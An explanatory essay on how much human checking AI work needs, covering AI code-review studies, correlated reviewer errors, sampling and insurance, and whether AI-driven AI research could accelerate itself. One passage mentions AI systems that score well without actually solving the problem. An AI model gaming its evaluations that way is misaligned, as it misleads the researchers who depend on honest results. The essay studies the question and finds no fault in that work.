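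Few other products can be checked this way. Software can have formal proofs too, but somebody has to write down exactly what the program should do. In accounting, a computer can confirm that the columns add up and that every payment matches an invoice, but it cannot detect from the documents alone that an invoice is for work nobody did.

### Faults that take years to appear

For much other work, neither a computer nor an expert can quickly tell whether the result is right. An accountant may overestimate how much of a customer's unpaid bills will be collected, and nobody finds out until the customer goes bankrupt two years later. The same is true of much legal drafting, building design and medical advice. Feedback time, Catalini and colleagues' measure of the wait before a mistake becomes apparent, is long in all of these fields.

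When mistakes take a long time to surface, it is hard to justify less checking, even if AI systems have become very reliable. A firm that wants to stop reviewing an AI system's valuations needs evidence that they are rarely wrong. If mistakes take two years to surface, the evidence arrives two years late, when the firm is probably using a different system. Anthropic released three new frontier models between September 2025 and February 2026, during the period that He and colleagues studied. A good record for one model is some reason to trust its successor, but a new model can also make new kinds of mistakes.

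A firm can avoid the delay by testing a new model on old cases whose outcomes are known. For example, it could give the model customer records from five years ago and compare its valuations with what those customers eventually paid. This works if old cases resemble new ones and the model did not learn the outcomes in training. It is less useful for a new type of business or a kind of fraud that nobody has yet discovered. So h may fall quickly in mathematics and routine programming while changing little in work with slow feedback.

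### AI systems that review AI work

If AI systems could also review the work, people could skip much of the checking even where there are no tests or formal proofs. Finding a fault is often easier than avoiding it, and a firm can get more AI review by buying more compute. If AI review became good enough to rely on, h would fall toward zero and AI labor would become autonomous.

AI review of code is improving quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 1,000 old pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. The systems were not told that there was a bug to find. The best one, Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. The share of missed bugs therefore fell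 by almost half.

Some of the bugs had got past whatever review took place, and people found them only after merging the code. The best system found 64.2 percent of these bugs, so AI review can catch mistakes that people miss.

Its results were worse on 800 further pull requests from a large company's private code, with detection rates up to 25.5 percent lower. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can recognize only by knowing the rest of the project. These results may be a better guide to ordinary business software, and they avoid the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. The test measures only how many known bugs a system finds and doesn't count false alarms, which take up a person's time.

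If an AI reviewer finds 72 percent of bugs and the rest could be anywhere, a person who wants to find them still has to read every change. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to report more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. AI review would save more checking if people knew which changes it handles badly. Yang and colleagues found that it misses more bugs in large, varied changes and more that depend on distant parts of the program, so a company could have people review those changes and leave simpler ones to AI. Yang and colleagues still recommend keeping people involved.

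Their results also show that extra compute can replace some human checking, but the gains are small for the added cost. Making one model reason for longer raised its detection rate from 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost, while better instructions improved it by up to 5.8 percent at only 10 percent more cost. Much of the recent progress came from better models rather than extra compute.

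### When worker and checker make the same mistakes

How serious Catalini and colleagues' objection about shared blind spots is depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

Suppose 10 percent of an AI system's work contains an error and a reviewer misses 28 percent of the errors. After one review, 2.8 percent of the work is still wrong. A second reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's reduces this to 0.8 percent, and a third to 0.2 percent. A firm could reach almost any standard of accuracy by paying for more such reviews.

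Now suppose that a fifth of all errors are of a kind that no such system recognizes. The first reviewer still misses 28 percent of the errors. But after the second review 2.1 percent of the work is wrong, and further reviews can't reduce that below 2 percent. So someone who sees many AI reviewers agree may be much more confident than the evidence justifies.

The small gain from using several agents in Yang and colleagues' tests fits the second case better. If two reviewers each found 72 percent of bugs and their misses were independent, together they would find 92 percent. But the limit of five comments, or the way the agents divided up the work, could also have kept the gain small, so the result does not measure how often the agents miss the same bugs.

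Giving reviewers different information may help. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading description of the change they were reviewing. Sumner withheld the writer's reasoning from his reviewers, which protects against this. Using models from different developers may also help, although models trained on much of the same text could still make the same mistakes.

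Running a program is a more independent check than getting another opinion, because the result does not depend on any model's judgment. Shared blind spots are therefore a stronger objection in work such as valuing unpaid bills, where nobody can run the result to see whether it works. Yet even the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' study ran code in fewer than 10 percent of its steps.

### Checking a sample

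A firm can also reduce checking by reviewing a random sample. If n randomly chosen sets of accounts contain no errors, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 percent of its accounts are wrong, it needs to review about 300 sets and find no errors, however many sets it produces. At 10 hours each, the review takes 3,000 hours. If the firm produces 10,000 sets that would each have taken a person 100 hours, h is 0.003, and if it produces a million, h is 0.00003.

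The firm needs a much larger sample when it can tolerate only very rare errors. To show that fewer than one set in 10,000 is wrong, it would have to check 30,000 sets and find no errors. A firm that produces only 10,000 cannot show this even by checking them all, though it could then correct the errors it found. The firm also has to start again when it changes to a new AI system, unless it has good reason to think the new one is no worse.

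Sampling also leaves the errors in the unchecked accounts. Suppose one set of accounts in 10,000 contains an error that costs $10 million. The expected loss is $1,000 per set. A 10-hour review by an accountant who charges $100 an hour also costs $1,000, so checking every set breaks even only if she always finds the error. If the error costs $100 million, the firm should check every set, even though she will find nothing wrong in 9,999 out of 10,000.

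### Insuring the rest

Instead of checking everything, the firm could buy insurance. If one set in 10,000 contains a $10 million error, an insurer has to charge about $1,000 per set to cover expected claims, plus its own costs. Paying for losses doesn't use up skilled workers' hours, so insurance could let AI labor grow past the limit set by the number of checkers. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring outcomes to become one of the scarce and valuable services in an economy with cheap AI labor.

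But the insurer needs to know the error rate, and like the firm, it has difficulty estimating it when errors are rare or slow to appear. It may require reviews before it offers cover, which would only move the checking to another company.

Insurance also works badly if many clients suffer losses at once. If errors are independent, the insurer in the example will very rarely face more than five claims in a year. If all 10,000 clients use the same AI system and it has one hidden flaw, they may all make the same mistake. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer would owe $100 billion. No ordinary insurer could pay that, so a $1,000 premium would buy clients little protection. Insurance is more likely to replace checking when errors are frequent and small, because insurers can learn the error rate quickly and survive a bad year.

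## Whether checked AI can speed up AI research enough to sustain itself

AI research could speed up even while most of the economy still relies on people to check AI's work. A researcher can test whether a new training method saves computing power by running it and measuring the result, so a machine does much of the checking. If AI labor becomes useful enough in this one field, AI progress inside a few companies could start to speed up further progress.

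Better AI systems add to a company's research effort, which produces better algorithms, and those algorithms turn the same computing power into still better AI systems. Other technologies have similar loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, but each advance in chips has still taken more research effort than the last. A loop speeds up progress only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

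*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how much AI must speed up AI research to reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Progress would still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than the machines improved.

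### Three numbers that must multiply to more than one

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the loop to one condition:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu write the return to research as λ/φ. It is about 0.32 in the US economy as a whole, but it seems to be higher in AI. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a model of a given quality takes about a third as much training compute as it did the year before. The number of researchers and the amount of compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have grown at about the same rate, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1.

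The estimate of how capability responds to better algorithms uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. Past models show how much the score rises with training compute. If better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, the elasticity is about 6.5, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index and a doubling adds about 4.5.

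The remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, is the least certain, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for progress to sustain itself. If algorithms improve by 1 percent, the index rises by 0.065 points, but further improvements become harder to find. With a return of 1, the company then needs 1 percent more research effort to keep progress at its old rate. For the 0.065-point gain to produce that increase, each full point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Above that level, progress accelerates.

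Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

### Why the actual figure is probably below 9 percent

To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

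Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It comes from a survey in which employees judged their own productivity. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. The fourfold figure also comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain and the index score are for different models.

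Even an accurate estimate of how much faster people work would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs compute for experiments. If salaries make up a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between people and compute is 1, making every researcher four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per index point.

Measures of how much AI accelerates current work may also overstate the gain if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. If Claude produces ten charts where a researcher would have made two, she may report a fivefold gain even though the extra eight taught her little.

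But the average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research effort is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain over the same eight points was only twofold, each would have added 9 percent.

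OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more valuable to its researchers, but without the starting share, it does not show how much they gained.

Spending shares offer another way to estimate the missing number, which is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. If a company divides its budget efficiently, this response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by a measure of how far better AI can replace more AI. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study to put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. No AI company publishes this share, and the 2023 study may be out of date.

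The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate differ widely. In the table, research inputs always grow threefold a year, and only the rate of algorithmic progress changes.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Return to research | Research effort each index point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 percent |
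| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent |

The highest estimate covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage. If the tenfold estimate is right, a response of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although 3 percent would not. But research inputs have probably grown faster as companies have used more AI, which would lower the return again. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

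### People inside the loop

The condition depends only on how much the next improvement in AI adds to research effort, so AI doesn't have to do all the research. An AI system that drafts code for people to review could satisfy it if each new index point made the whole team at least 15 percent more productive.

Keeping this up is harder, because extra AI labor helps less and less if people still have to choose the experiments or check the results. In the earlier illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from 1 percent more AI labor falls from 0.9 percent to less than 0.1 percent once there are a hundred hours of AI labor for every hour of checking. The middle term of the condition shrinks in the same way. A company could therefore pass the threshold, make accelerating progress for a while, and drop below it again because its human researchers were fully occupied. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial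 Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) builds such bottlenecks into a model of research in general.

Under a strict checking requirement, once the researchers are fully occupied, better AI increases research effort only by lowering h. Even if labor were the only input to research, each index point would have to cut h by about 14 percent, taking it from 0.1 to about 0.01 over 16 points. Anthropic's models gained those 16 points in less than 19 months, so h would have had to fall much faster than the 23 percent a year needed to sustain 30 percent growth in the wider economy.

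AI research is easier to check in some ways, because a company can measure whether a new training method reduces computing costs without having anyone read all the code behind it. But experiments don't show which question to study next, so researchers would still have to decide that. They would also have to catch misleading results, which can occur when an AI system finds a way to score well without solving the problem.

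### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

A single capability score combines two kinds of improvement that Tadepalli (2026) separates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. He argues that many weak researchers cannot replace a very good one, whereas standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

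In Tadepalli's model, neither reducing the compute AI needs for each task nor extending AI to more tasks can sustain acceleration alone. If AI needs less compute but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much compute for each as before, a company with a fixed number of chips has to spread the same number of AI workers over more tasks. Reducing compute needs has the same role as population growth in ordinary growth models, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

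Full automation isn't necessary in this model either. People always keep some tasks, but their share can shrink toward zero. If they keep a share u, unlimited AI labor can raise research effort to at most (1/u)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people could do alone, by the same formula Erdil and Besiroglu use for a surge in output. At Tadepalli's elasticity (σ) of 0.61, halving u raises this limit almost sixfold. Acceleration can continue if the limit rises fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

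To measure how quickly u shrinks, Tadepalli combines two sets of data from METR. The length of tasks that AI completes with 50 percent success doubled every 131 days after 2023. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling puts about 60 percent of the remaining work within AI's reach. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more training compute, which the model holds fixed.

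For AI to sustain the speedup in AI research, each doubling of a company's cumulative research must at least double both the ceiling set by human tasks and the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute. Tadepalli estimates that the ceiling rises about elevenfold but output per unit of compute only 2.1-fold. Output per unit of compute therefore barely meets the requirement and is the more likely obstacle.

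He then varies all the estimates at random within their plausible ranges. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the 200,000 trials:

| Condition | Central estimate (must exceed 1) | Trials in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of compute rises fast enough | 1.07 | 56 percent |
| Share of tasks AI can do rises fast enough | 3.45 | 85 percent |
| Both | 1.07 | 49 percent |

Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure mainly reflects uncertainty about how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Existing estimates of that pace differ by a factor of more than ten. The two conditions never hold together in the fifth of trials with the slowest pace, but they do in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

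The estimate for the share of tasks is less secure than it looks, because it uses 96 tasks from METR's tests and the work inside an AI company could contain many more long tasks. The estimate of 3.45 falls to about 1.4 under either of two changes alone: using Tadepalli's most pessimistic assumption about task lengths, or setting σ to zero, so that nothing can make up for a missing human task. With both changes, it falls to about 0.5 and the condition fails.

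The model also assumes that once AI can do a task, nobody has to check the result. If researchers had to check every result at h = 0.1, research effort could never exceed ten times what they could do by hand, even if AI did every task. For acceleration to continue, h would have to halve every time cumulative research doubled.

### If AI did all the research

Under full automation, a 1 percent improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run 1 percent more AI researchers, so the last two terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition would multiply to 1. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research alone were above 1.

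Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That range covers only central estimates, so it understates the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill's range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models but 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and an earlier study of chess programs found a return of about 0.83. These returns were also measured in research done by people. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

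### Experiments that need compute

Even fully automated research could run short of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labor can replace this compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the same model.

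In the first version, research depends on the total amount of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought so much more of it that salaries became a smaller share of their costs. This suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other, and Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Millions of AI researchers could then make up for limited compute by designing better experiments and running fewer of them.

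The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Because those models grew quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests they had no good substitute for large experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

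Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle which version is right. They have only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and they assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 percent. A wrong ratio would not by itself change the estimated elasticity, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

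The dispute is over how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they predict it well, a company can test many ideas with little compute. Otherwise, compute limits AI research much as checkers limit an accounting firm, because each idea has to wait for a test that the company cannot skip.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

A fully automated loop could be slowed by compute and also by the generation time, which is the time a company needs to go from one improved AI system to the next. Many economic models treat improvement as continuous and predict that capabilities reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks toward zero.

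Training runs at the largest scale can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If people also needed a month to test each new model before relying on it, a company could complete only three rounds of training and testing a year, however much each model improved on the last. Companies can shorten each round by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

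Progress can be very fast even with a minimum generation time. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Human checks between generations could therefore prevent the most extreme kind of explosion while still letting progress accelerate.

### Loops that pay for more compute

The calculation so far assumes that compute stays fixed. But AI companies use revenue from their products to buy more chips, which creates a second, economic loop. Under Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition, the contributions of the research loop and the economic loops must add up to more than 1. At 9 percent per index point, the research loop contributes about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply more than about 0.4. These loops are slower, because factories and data centers take time to build, and much of the money now comes from investors who expect future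 profits.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these connections across several research fields. Progress in one field helps the others, as when better software speeds up chip design, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years.

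This is the strongest case that the wider economy needs very little automation for growth to explode. But it requires complete automation of software research in addition to the 5 percent, with no people left to check that research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues reply that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

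### What happens inside the AI companies

The best evidence on whether the loop is getting stronger comes from AI companies, which choose what to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, with people supervising at a high level. In March the figure was 1 percent, according to Chan and colleagues. To calculate this share, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by how much staff time each took, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli could not use the results to estimate his model because Anthropic has not published the categories or their ratings.

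The share has risen fast, but it does not measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26 percent of research tasks without human help, then under Tadepalli's model research effort could rise by a factor of at most 2.2, even with unlimited AI labor. The limit would be lower if people had to supervise the AI, and higher if AI also helped with the other 74 percent of the work.

OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence of how much people still take part. In September 2026, the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI's agents worked on for four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so this does not give a value for h. It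 does show that much of the longer work is still checked assistance.

Anthropic similarly acknowledged in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that AI systems were doing a growing share of development work but could not yet design their own successors ("We are not there yet"). By then, its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though, as with other software, more code does not necessarily mean proportionally more progress.

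A more recent estimate comes from METR, an outside organization that studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. According to a summary by the nonprofit Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. It found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

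If this estimate is right, checked assistance has already sped up AI research substantially, but a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing during this time, and its progress could stay at the new pace once AI has sped up the tasks it is good at.

A new training method can speed up AI progress without any loop in which AI improves AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration. The best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

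### From faster research to a faster economy

Self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would not necessarily speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to sustain the acceleration, so AI could become far better at making software run efficiently while improving slowly at nursing or managing a building site.

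They expect narrow acceleration to come first because AI improves most easily at work that can be checked quickly and reliably. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times, run each answer and learn from the ones that work. The same is true of games, much of mathematics and parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

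Even within AI research, some problems are much easier to check than others. A company can quickly measure whether a change makes an existing model cheaper to run, but it may need a large training run to find out whether a new design is better. If a system's computing costs come equally from two processes and AI can improve only one of them, AI can at most halve the total cost, by making that process free. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve limits it.

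Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. An AI system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help where data are scarce. Davidson argued earlier that automated researchers could work out how to automate production. This is plausible if they are good at every kind of research, but less so if their advantage is limited to problems that a computer can check.

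So far, large gains in AI capability have had little measurable effect on most businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Executives may underestimate systems they have not yet used, but faster AI research would not by itself remove the reasons for slow adoption. It would also do little to lower h in work such as valuing unpaid bills, where mistakes take years to appear.
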